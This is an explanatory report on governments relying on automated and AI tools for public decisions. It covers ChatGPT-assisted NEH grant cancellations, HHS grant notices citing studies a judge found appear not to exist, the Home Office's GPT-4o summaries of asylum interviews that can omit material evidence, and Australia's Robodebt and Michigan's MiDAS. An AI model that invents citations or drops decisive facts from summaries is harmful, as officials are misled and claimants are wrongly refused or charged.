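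According to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon permanently barred the government from "enforcing, implementing, or giving any effect to" the mass termination. An earlier interim order had stopped NEH from committing the money elsewhere. The ruling does not bind other judges because it is a trial court's decision.

### Seven citations for "body literacy"

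The second case concerns two notices that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published on 23 June 2026, inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Grantees would have to teach "body literacy", by which HHS meant an understanding of how a healthy body works. The notices cited seven articles in support. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for organisations suing HHS, looked for the articles and said in a sworn statement that two appeared to be entirely made up. She also said that three had not been published in the journals HHS named, though articles with similar titles had been published elsewhere.

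Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the real articles did not support HHS's claims either. One dealt with sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make sexual decisions. Another reviewed fertility awareness-based family planning methods, but HHS had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. Talmor did not challenge the other two citations.

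The missing evidence mattered because Congress requires three quarters of the grant funds to go to replicating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The remaining quarter is for developing and testing new ideas. HHS required body literacy for both, although it admitted in the notice for the larger fund that there was a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Grantees could not replicate programmes that had never been run. Even seven genuine articles might not have justified the requirement for the larger fund, because promising research is a reason to test an idea with the smaller one.

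In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" for which HHS cited them. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but did not find that AI had written the notices or identify a tool or an author. A careless person working from memory might put three real articles in the wrong journals, but carelessness is a less likely explanation for the two invented articles.

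The judge wrote "appear" in a ruling made at an early stage, without the full administrative record, and relied on a statement from the challengers' side that HHS had not rebutted. Crosscheck therefore overstates the ruling when it reports that he "found" HHS had built its policy on citations that do not exist. The passage is short, and he had several other grounds for thinking the policy arbitrary. HHS had used vague terms, had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier approach, and had offered no evidence for requiring every grantee to teach abstinence. The policy would probably have failed even if its citations had been accurate. The Quebec award was different because the arbitrator had no other authorities to rely on.

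At the hearing, government lawyers suggested that not all the teaching had to cover body literacy or abstinence. In line with *Chenery*, the judge refused to consider this softer version because it came from the lawyers and not the agency.

### An order that stopped the policy but not the cancellations

*Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS on 19 August from carrying out the policy until a final ruling. HHS therefore could not award money under the new notices, but it could still issue others under the earlier rules.

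The judge did not restore the grants that HHS had already ended. HHS had cancelled nearly all the existing awards, which were due to run until 2028, three days after publishing the notices. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had begun laying off staff. King County in Washington State expected to run out of money for a study within two months, which would largely waste three years of work. The judge accepted that these harms were serious but was unsure whether his court had the power to reinstate the grants. The plaintiffs could compete for new funding on fairer terms, but this may do little for programmes that have already closed.

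The parties filed a joint status report on 1 September, and Crosscheck found no notice of appeal on the docket that day. Two days later, government lawyers in a separate suit used the case as a contrast, under the heading "Hennepin County Illustrates What This Case Lacks" (*Defendants Combined Reply re Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

### What it took to find the errors

Talmor needed about three weeks and a literature search to find the false citations. Anyone at HHS could have done the same search before publication, without knowing how the notices were written. Finding out how DOGE had chosen which humanities grants to cancel took more than eight months, a court order and sworn testimony, because its rationales were in internal spreadsheets and the cancellation letters gave other reasons. ChatGPT's rationales had no citations to check, so somebody had to compare each one with the project it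 described, as McDonald did with a few of them.

The court in New York knew who had used ChatGPT, what they had asked and what it had answered. In the HHS case, it is clear which citations are wrong but not how they got into the notices. Drafts, prompts or emails might show how, if HHS kept them and has to produce them later in the case.

### Why no vendor or official had to pay

The plaintiffs in New York asked the court to undo the cancellations, not to award damages. Under the Tucker Act, anyone who claims more than $10,000 from the federal government under a contract must generally sue in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but has no general power to order an agency to reverse a decision. It also cannot hear a claim while the same plaintiff has another suit pending on substantially the same facts. The plaintiffs therefore had to choose which remedy to pursue first.

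Undoing the cancellations may eventually release grant money that NEH had already awarded, but it does not make up for the harm done in the meantime. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about the theft of antiquities from a temple. She alleged that NEH had required her to take a year's leave to write it, and DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before the year was due to start.

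The Tucker Act also helps explain why the New York grantees won back their awards and the pregnancy-prevention grantees did not. McMahon held that constitutional claims could stay in her court, but in Washington it was unclear whether the judge could reinstate a grant under the Administrative Procedure Act, which usually governs complaints that an agency's reason is false or unsupported. For now, a grantee who loses money for an unconstitutional reason may have a clearer route to recovering it than one who loses it for a fabricated reason.

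Fox and Cavanaugh were sued only in their official capacities, which in effect made the suit one against the government. To make them pay personally, the grantees would have had to bring a different claim and overcome official immunity. Nobody sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The grants created no contract between the grantees and OpenAI, and McMahon traced the injury to the question DOGE asked and how it used the answers. Her rule determines who is accountable to the grantees, but not whether an agency could recover its own losses from a vendor. In the HHS case, nobody has identified a tool, so there is no known vendor to sue.

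### Would the rule help someone refused a benefit?

Suppose the man with the spinal injury, from the invented case at the start, challenges the refusal of home care. The agency would have to answer for the refusal anyway, but under McMahon's rule it would also have to answer for the explanation. Once it had put the imaginary visit of 3 March in a signed letter, it could not argue that the visit was merely context from a drafting tool.

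McMahon limited her rule to constitutional purposes, but her reasoning would apply equally well to other claims. An agency that chooses a tool, sets it a question and acts on the answer is responsible for that answer whichever law the claimant relies on. The man would still need a law to rely on. He would have to argue that the agency lacked evidence for its finding, broke the rules of the benefit scheme or denied him a fair procedure, because inventing a visit is not discrimination and does not punish anyone's opinions. Those arguments look strong on his facts, though the late form could still weaken his case.

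Adoption would be harder to show if the AI had only summarised the file or produced a score, and an official had then written the letter. The agency could say that the official had reached an independent view. It might even show that its officials reject one AI recommendation in ten, which DOGE could not have done. That would be evidence that officials generally review recommendations, but this man would need the decision record to find out whether anyone had done so in his case. The New York plaintiffs included national scholarly associations with lawyers who could question officials under oath, and someone appealing a single refusal will rarely have that help.

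If a private insurer had refused the care, the patient could not normally bring the constitutional claims, because the First and Fifth Amendments restrain government. Sidley expects the same principle to matter for companies, but a patient would have to establish it through the health plan's terms or insurance law.

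## United Kingdom: AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the United Kingdom's interior ministry, has two AI tools that condense evidence for asylum caseworkers, who then decide each claim and write the reasons. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions using the department's notes on conditions in other countries.

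Much of what the public knows about the tools comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), based on a six-month investigation by the digital rights organisation and two MPs. According to the group, both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department gave the policy search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025, and the summary tool to all caseworkers from April 2026. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the department developed both tools with the company Methods Analytics.

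### How an omission becomes a reason for refusal

To get refugee status, a claimant needs a well-founded fear of persecution. The caseworker first decides whether the claimant has a characteristic that could attract persecution, such as a religion or a political opinion, and does fear persecution because of it, then whether persecution is reasonably likely if the claimant returns. The claimant's main chance to give evidence is an interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, quotes a Court of Appeal judge as saying that decision-makers are "required to take everything material into account".

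Suppose a woman says on page 6 of her transcript that police detained her after a protest and released her without charge. On page 41 she adds that officers have come to her mother's house twice since she left the country. The summary includes the detention but not the visits. The caseworker, who did not conduct the interview, reads the summary, looks up page 6 and writes that she "has not shown that the authorities remain interested in her".

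This is an unsupported justification, although nobody has fabricated anything. Every sentence in the summary is true, and the caseworker has drawn a sensible conclusion from it. The refusal looks sound to anyone who has not read page 41, so the error is much harder to spot than the one in Kémy Adé's Canadian refusal letter.

An omission can also damage a claimant's credibility. If she gives the wrong year on page 12 and corrects it on page 30, a summary that keeps both years but drops the correction will make her account look inconsistent.

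The policy search tool carries a similar risk because the country notes are already condensed. An answer that police protection is generally available could omit an exception for the claimant's minority group. But the Home Office designed this tool so that caseworkers need to open the full note, and it gives references. The summary tool in the pilot gave no references, so a caseworker who suspected a gap had to search the transcript. Johari (2026) makes the related point that the tool reconstructs the claimant's account without marking where its version differs from the original.

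### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes how the department tested both tools. In two decision-making units, 60 caseworkers used the summaries for eight weeks in May and June 2024, and 45 used them for another eight weeks that autumn. In each phase, 15 others worked without them. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without.

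Caseworkers with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes, or 32%, faster on average. This implies the review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summaries had no page references. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple.

Technical specialists checked every summary before it was used in the pilot. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Assessors later sampled decisions made with and without summaries and found them of similar quality, so the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality. That conclusion covers only summaries that a specialist had approved. The department has not published any test of what happens when a caseworker receives an inaccurate or incomplete summary, which matters because most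 summaries now go out unchecked.

Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase. Six answered after the second, and the Home Office left their responses out. It reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the first survey. In the first survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people may not notice automation bias in themselves.

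Between October and December 2024, the Home Office compared 50 users of the policy search tool with 30 non-users in two other units. Users saved an average of 37 minutes a case. Of the 39 users who answered the survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately and 5% (two people) were not. Just over half said they would continue using it. The Home Office published users' opinions of the tool's accuracy but no measured error rate.

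The department acknowledged that both pilots were small, that it had chosen units based on availability, and that the results relied on caseworkers' self-reports. It recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout and conducting a fuller evaluation afterwards.

### The 203 summaries checked since the rollout

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), which draws on the department's freedom-of-information replies, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for.

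The 45 failures are 22% of the 203 summaries. If the specialists picked the summaries at random, the true failure rate would probably lie between 17% and 28% (a 95% confidence interval). If all 19 unexplained summaries also failed, the rate in the sample would rise to 32%. There is no published evidence that the sample was random, and a sample that favoured difficult cases would make the tool look worse than it is.

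Summaries that failed or were flagged went to a second review. Of these 56 summaries, 30 failed again, which is 15% of the original 203. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes Open Rights Group as calling both rates "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%.

The three percentages measure different things. In the pilot, specialists reviewed every summary and removed any with inaccurate or missing information. In the live checks, according to a September reply quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or less for factual consistency with the interview. An accurate but useless summary would therefore fail the live check, though it might have passed the pilot's. A summary that left out something important could fail the pilot's check but pass the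 live one.

One of the five criteria on the marking form is relevance, which covers whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A specialist might still mark a summary with an obvious omission as not useful. However, a summary like the invented example, which includes the protest and the arrest but omits the visits, could give a caseworker a good enough overview to pass. The pass rate is therefore a poor guide to how often summaries omit important facts, the error most likely to lead to a refusal that looks sound.

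A failed summary may not have led to a wrong decision. The caseworker may have read the transcript and noticed the mistake, the mistake may have been about a minor fact, or the claimant may have received refugee status anyway. A caseworker can also wrongly refuse someone after relying on a summary that passed. The Home Office could learn more by comparing the decisions in the 45 failed cases with the full transcripts, but it has published no such comparison.

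Open Rights Group's estimate that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many the tool produced. The 0.3% comes from dividing the 203 checked summaries by about 70,000, which is four months at an average of 17,515 cases a month. That seems too many new summaries for four months, because the number of people waiting for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. Some of the 70,000 cases may have needed no summary, or the monthly figures may count the same case more than once. The vast majority of summaries went unchecked, since even if the tool produced only 20,000, the share checked would be about 1%.

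Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, and they made seven reports in four months. That is very few if close to a fifth of summaries are defective, but a busy caseworker who spots an error may correct for it without reporting it.

There is even less evidence about the policy search tool. In April 2026 the Home Office told Parliament that specialist testing of the tool "continues", according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August Anna Turley, then the responsible minister, had confirmed that the testing had ended.

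### What claimants can see

Claimants can obtain the transcript and audio recording of their interview and correct the transcript, but they do not get to see the summary. Turley wrote in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim". UK data protection law generally lets people request the personal data an organisation holds about them, but a claimant who does not know that a summary exists has little reason to ask for it.

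The woman in the invented case would probably still find the error in her refusal letter, because she knows what she said about her mother's house. She could point to page 41 on appeal, where a tribunal judge would look at the evidence. But she could not tell why the caseworker wrote that sentence. The caseworker may have read page 41 and disbelieved her, which should have been explained, or may never have read it and so ignored material evidence. Her lawyer would need the summary to tell which happened, and preferably a record of what the caseworker opened.

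Judges on appeal can therefore correct an individual outcome without finding out that AI contributed to the error. This protects claimants who appeal, but it gives the Home Office no information about how often its tool misleads caseworkers. The department has in any case struggled to learn from appeals. After it changed its casework database, it could not give decision-making units data on the results of their appeals.

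### The arguments in the March 2026 legal opinion

In a legal opinion for Open Rights Group, lawyers conclude that fairness entitles claimants to know that AI is in use and how, and to receive the text it generates. They think the current practice of not telling claimants is likely to be unlawful. The opinion is advice to a group that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, not a court ruling. The lawyers expect the courts to consider such questions in due course.

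A caseworker has to read the transcript to make notes on it, but can use an AI summary instead of reading it. This weakens an argument the Home Office could make against disclosure, that caseworkers have always made private notes on transcripts and nobody expects claimants to correct them. The summary is also already a finished document, so sharing it would take little effort. Perhaps the strongest practical reason for disclosure is that the claimant is the person best placed to notice an omission.

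In the lawyers' view, the department breaches data protection rules if the tool produces inaccurate summaries of personal data, if nobody tells claimants that the tool will be used, or if claimants cannot obtain the summary in order to correct errors. The argument is easier to make about a false statement, such as a wrong date of arrest, than about an omission, because everything left in the summary may be accurate. But UK data protection law also gives people a right to have incomplete data completed, so the woman could ask for the visits to be added if she had the summary.

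Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The lawyers say they cannot be satisfied that the Home Office met this duty because it has not published its equality impact assessments. The department says it completed them and that they show compliance. It refused to give the legal campaign group Foxglove the assessment for the summary tool, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. In the pilot, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test every group. The public evidence therefore does not show that the summaries work worse for some claimants, but it is too limited to rule this out.

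The lawyers also argue that the department must monitor the tools' accuracy, because a public authority has to take reasonable steps to inform itself. They add that a decision may be unlawful if it rests on a material error of fact, or if the caseworker relied on a summary that left out relevant evidence. They doubt that an assessment exposed to such errors would be rigorous enough under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits returning people to torture or inhuman treatment. The low number of live checks strengthens the argument about monitoring, but it would help an individual claimant less, because she would still have to show that something went wrong in her own case.

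### The Playbook and the register

In February 2025 the government published the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, guidance for departments that calls for meaningful human control, openness and proper checks that a system works. Open Rights Group reported in June 2026 that the Home Office, in reply to a parliamentary question tabled in April, had confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles and had referred to its pilots. The pilots ended in December 2024, before the Playbook was published. But the Playbook had been available for five months when the policy search tool reached all decision-makers, and for more than a year when the summary tool did.

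The Playbook is guidance, not legislation, so breaching it does not by itself make a refusal unlawful. According to the legal opinion, though, it will probably inform what courts consider reasonable and fair.

The government also keeps a public register of the algorithmic tools that departments use. Illingworth found only one Home Office entry, for a visitor visa tool, and no entry for either asylum tool. Other public bodies that use AI to summarise documents, including the schools inspectorate and the courts and prosecution services, have registered their tools. The Home Office said that it started development before registration became mandatory and is completing the records retrospectively. It has also refused to publish the prompts behind the summary tool. In the New York grants case, the prompts showed that the question favoured a particular answer. In the asylum summary tool, an instruction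 to keep the summary short or to focus on inconsistencies could affect which facts it includes.

### Testing the reply that caseworkers decide

A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make asylum decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department has also told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. If they do, they should usually notice when a summary leaves out something important.

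Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes the Home Office says the tool saves are minutes caseworkers would otherwise spend reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This objection is good but not conclusive, because the pilot's average times don't show whether caseworkers skipped parts of the transcript. For a 50-page transcript, those averages would mean about a minute a page instead of nearly a minute and a half. A caseworker who already knows the outline of a story might read every page at that speed, while another might read the ten pages that seem to matter and ignore the rest.

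A caseworker who conducted the interview may remember the woman describing the visits. In a survey by the borders inspectorate, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often used an "interview-decide" model, which appears to mean that the same person conducts the interview and decides the claim. When someone else decides, a bad summary is more likely to affect the decision.

Caseworkers' working conditions make thorough reading less likely. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports inspectors' findings from June to December 2025. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July. Of 252 caseworkers surveyed, 84% believed senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 86% disagreed that the targets were at the right level. The annual attrition rate was 42%, and people typically left after about 11 months. The inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions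 were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%. The target was 75%.

These problems existed before the summary tool reached most caseworkers. Only six of those surveyed had used it, so Tuckett's findings cannot show that it made decisions worse. An overworked caseworker with a decent summary may even miss less than one who skims 50 pages without one, which is a reason to measure the tool's effect on decisions. But this comparison assumes that some caseworkers skim, which conflicts with the department's assurance that every caseworker reads everything.

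The Home Office's routine quality check offers limited protection. Assessors ask whether the caseworker considered all the documents supporting the claim, but they do not check the summary. An assessor would have to read the transcript to discover that the reasoning left out page 41, and the department aims to sample 2% of decisions. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, although the department did not permit Copilot for this work. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

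Open Rights Group also disputes that the tools have made the system faster. It calculates that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% below the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. So the saving of 23 minutes per transcript has not produced an obvious gain overall. The summaries may not have caused the slowdown, since staffing and the mix of cases may have changed.

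A campaigner at Open Rights Group told WIRED that the inspectorate has asked the group for more information as it chooses its topics for next year. The inspectorate would not confirm whether it is considering an inspection of the tools. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit but has promised to publish updated evaluations of the rollout.

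## Australia and Michigan: who paid for automated benefit debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme and MiDAS, a computer system for unemployment benefits in the US state of Michigan, did arithmetic, followed fixed rules and filled in standard letters rather than writing free text. But both sent people official reasons that the evidence did not support, telling them that they owed money or had committed fraud. In the Canadian and New York cases, the most that people could expect was a reopened file or a restored grant. Claimants in Australia and Michigan also sought compensation, and resolving those claims took more than six years in Australia and more than eight in Michigan.

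### How an average became a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services checked the earnings people had reported against income data from the tax office. The tax data showed a total for a longer period, often a year, so the department spread it evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging. If the average was higher than what a person had reported, the department treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

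Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports zero income every fortnight and receives the correct benefit of A$500. Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. If, for simplicity, nobody who earns A$1,000 a fortnight qualifies for the benefit, she now appears to owe 13 times A$500, or A$6,500. The average also understates her earnings for the months when she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error does not reduce the debt.

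The tax office's total and the division are both correct, but the statement that she earned A$1,000 in the fortnight is false, because she earned nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia thought it should have been obvious to those in charge that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

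Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy, and if she did not send enough information, it decided that she owed the money. It could then deduct the debt from later benefits or take it from her tax refund or bank account. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme covered benefits paid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The woman in the example could clear herself with payslips showing when her job ended, but only if she still had them or could get them from her old employer, and understood why they mattered.

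Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The federal government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but an average could not show which ones.

### The government concedes

The tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected averaging in many decisions, but each decision dealt with only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The same month, it conceded a test case that Deanna Amato had brought over her own debt, and the Federal Court declared by consent that the debt was invalid. The government conceded that an average could not show what Amato had earned in a particular fortnight, so the decision-maker had no basis for concluding that she owed anything.

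A class action that began on 19 November 2019 sought money for everyone else. The claimants asked for restitution, the return of money the government had no right to keep, and for negligence damages, including for distress. The parties settled in November 2020, and Murphy approved the terms in June 2021. Without admitting liability, the Commonwealth agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of refunds of the debts. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest. Divided among the 381,000 people who had paid, it would have been less than A$300 each, leaving little to compensate them for distress.

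Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew, rather than should have known, that it was unlawful. He wrote that, given the choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. This affected the value of the case because the claimants' request for punitive damages relied on the allegation that the government knew.

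### What the Royal Commission found

A Royal Commission is a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify and agencies to hand over documents. Former judge Catherine Holmes led the one on Robodebt, which began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. She concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Albanese quoted her in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

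Her inquiry produced the evidence Murphy had found missing about what officials knew. The Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* recounts that the Department of Human Services set out the scheme's main features in June 2014 without identifying legislation as an obstacle. That November, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The scheme started anyway in July 2015. Neilson (2023), in *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports that in September 2017, when people were questioning whether averaging was lawful, lawyers at Social Services sought advice to justify it. Holmes's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), refers to "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

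This evidence supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, which would have been very hard to prove in 2021. Officials commit this civil wrong when they harm someone by exceeding their powers and either know that they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. In September 2024 the claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed against the settlement it had negotiated. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

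Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). He set aside the 2021 orders and allowed the claimants to add misfeasance to their case. He was much harsher than Murphy, writing that the people who designed and promoted the scheme had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights". But the misfeasance claim never went to trial, so no court has found that any particular official committed misfeasance.

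### What Robodebt recipients get

The whole package is worth A$548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Of this, A$13.5 million is for legal costs and up to A$60 million for working out and making the payments. SBS reported that Holmes had advised against a compensation scheme because she thought it would be too complex, and had recommended higher welfare payments instead. The A$60 million suggests that her concern about complexity was reasonable, although higher welfare payments would not have helped people who no longer received benefits.

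The company that financed the litigation receives A$35 million of the A$475 million in compensation. The eight people who led the class action and the appeal receive A$20,000 or A$25,000 each for their time and expenses. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that one of them, Katherine Prygodicz, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000. About A$440 million remains for some 125,000 registered claimants, an average of roughly A$3,500.

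Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual assessments from mid-2028. People who missed the final registration date in May 2026 generally get none of the new money, and any left over goes back to the government.

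Beach noted many documented deaths connected to Robodebt debts. The new settlement therefore also covers people who developed a recognised psychiatric illness because of such a death. They had no claim under the first settlement.

The Commonwealth pays all of this. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the amount it unlawfully demanded. Officials have faced a separate process, which can damage their careers but does not compensate anyone. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it and reported in March on whether their conduct was corrupt.

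### Changing the rules on automated decisions

Holmes also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would explain in plain language how they use automation, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. A new or existing body would have the power to audit the systems. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025.

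Parliament made a narrower change when it amended the Privacy Act in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, organisations, including federal agencies, must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect people and that a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, using personal information. Robodebt recipients would have learned from such a notice that a computer was involved, but not that it had averaged their income.

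Holmes's proposal would have revealed the averaging, but that might not have stopped the scheme, because it was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and ran for almost three more years. An auditor with access to the 2014 legal advice would have had a better chance of stopping it.

### Michigan: silence as evidence of fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013. When it flagged possible fraud, for example because an employer's wage report did not seem to match a person's claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. It then followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to answer, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states. Fraud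 depends on what a person intended, and an unanswered form is almost no evidence of intent.

Some people never saw the form. MiDAS reopened claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency often put its messages in an online account. Teddy Broe, who had collected benefits in 2013, told the agency he had missed its messages because he no longer used his account. By then it had billed him more than US$8,000.

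The agency also used its own version of averaging, spreading employers' quarterly wage figures over the weeks of each quarter. A person who lost a job in the sixth week would therefore appear to have been working while claiming benefits in the tenth. An error like this produced a debt in Australia, but in Michigan it could also lead to an accusation of fraud, with heavy penalties.

Grant Bauserman had collected benefits for about six months when two notices arrived in December 2014. One stated that he had been ineligible, and the other that he had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information. The agency demanded US$19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested on time through its website, but it took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. In September, after finally reviewing what he had submitted, the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his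 money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes both men's cases.

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. A federal Labor Department official then told the agency that every fraud finding needs a complete investigation and that an automated system may not make such findings. The agency's director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. In November the Labor Department formally concluded that the automatic findings had violated federal regulations.

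### How often MiDAS was wrong

Michigan re-examined the fraud findings itself. In the first batch, it checked 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93% (Associated Press, 2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures for 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator, or about 70% overall.

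Human investigators seem to have helped, though they still got nearly half their cases wrong. The cases they received may have been different from the start, so the comparison isn't a reliable test of human review.

These percentages are error rates for findings of *fraud*. The state said that in most of the reversed cases the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. This is hard to assess, because in many cases from an earlier batch nobody established whether there had been an overpayment. Of the 6,872 reversals in that batch among cases with some staff involvement, 72% were due to averaged quarterly wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which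 employers often did not do.

Michigan began refunding more than US$20.8 million. Only 13% of the reversals in that earlier batch led to a refund, often because the agency had not yet collected any of the penalty.

### Suing the state of Michigan

Bauserman filed a class action in September 2015, before the agency had cancelled his debt. The refund did not end the case, because he was also seeking damages for the agency's taking his money without proper notice or a hearing. He relied on the state constitution's guarantee of due process.

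The state argued that Bauserman had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month time limit started when the agency took a person's property, not when it sent the notice. The ruling let Bauserman's and Broe's claims proceed, but it restricted the class to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). This excluded anyone who had paid a false debt in 2014, however weak the evidence against them.

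The state also argued that courts could not award damages for a breach of the constitution when claimants had other remedies. In July 2022 the court rejected this by four votes to three. It held that people can claim damages from the state unless the constitution makes another branch of government responsible for enforcing the right, or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The ordinary benefit appeal was not adequate here because the claimants were challenging the seizure of their property, not asking the court to reconsider their eligibility. The majority reasoned that people cannot rely on a right that has no remedy. Justice Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a claim for damages.

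The majority also held that the state is answerable for its agents' actions whether or not they were following an official policy. Claimants therefore don't have to find a policy that caused the harm, or an individual official who can pay. But the court assumed the allegations were true, and within three months the state agreed to settle for US$20 million, so there was never a trial on whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights.

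A judge gave final approval to the US$20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the class had about 3,200 members, an average of US$6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said that everyone would get back more than they had lost, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation would get substantially more. But the agency attributes about 40,000 false accusations to computer errors, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Roughly one in twelve of those people shared in the settlement, and most of the rest had either paid nothing or paid too early to qualify.

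### Suing the officials and the vendors

Patti Jo Cahoo and others brought a separate federal case against nineteen agency employees and three contractors. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim against officials go ahead because any reasonable official would have known that taking property in the way the claimants described was unlawful.

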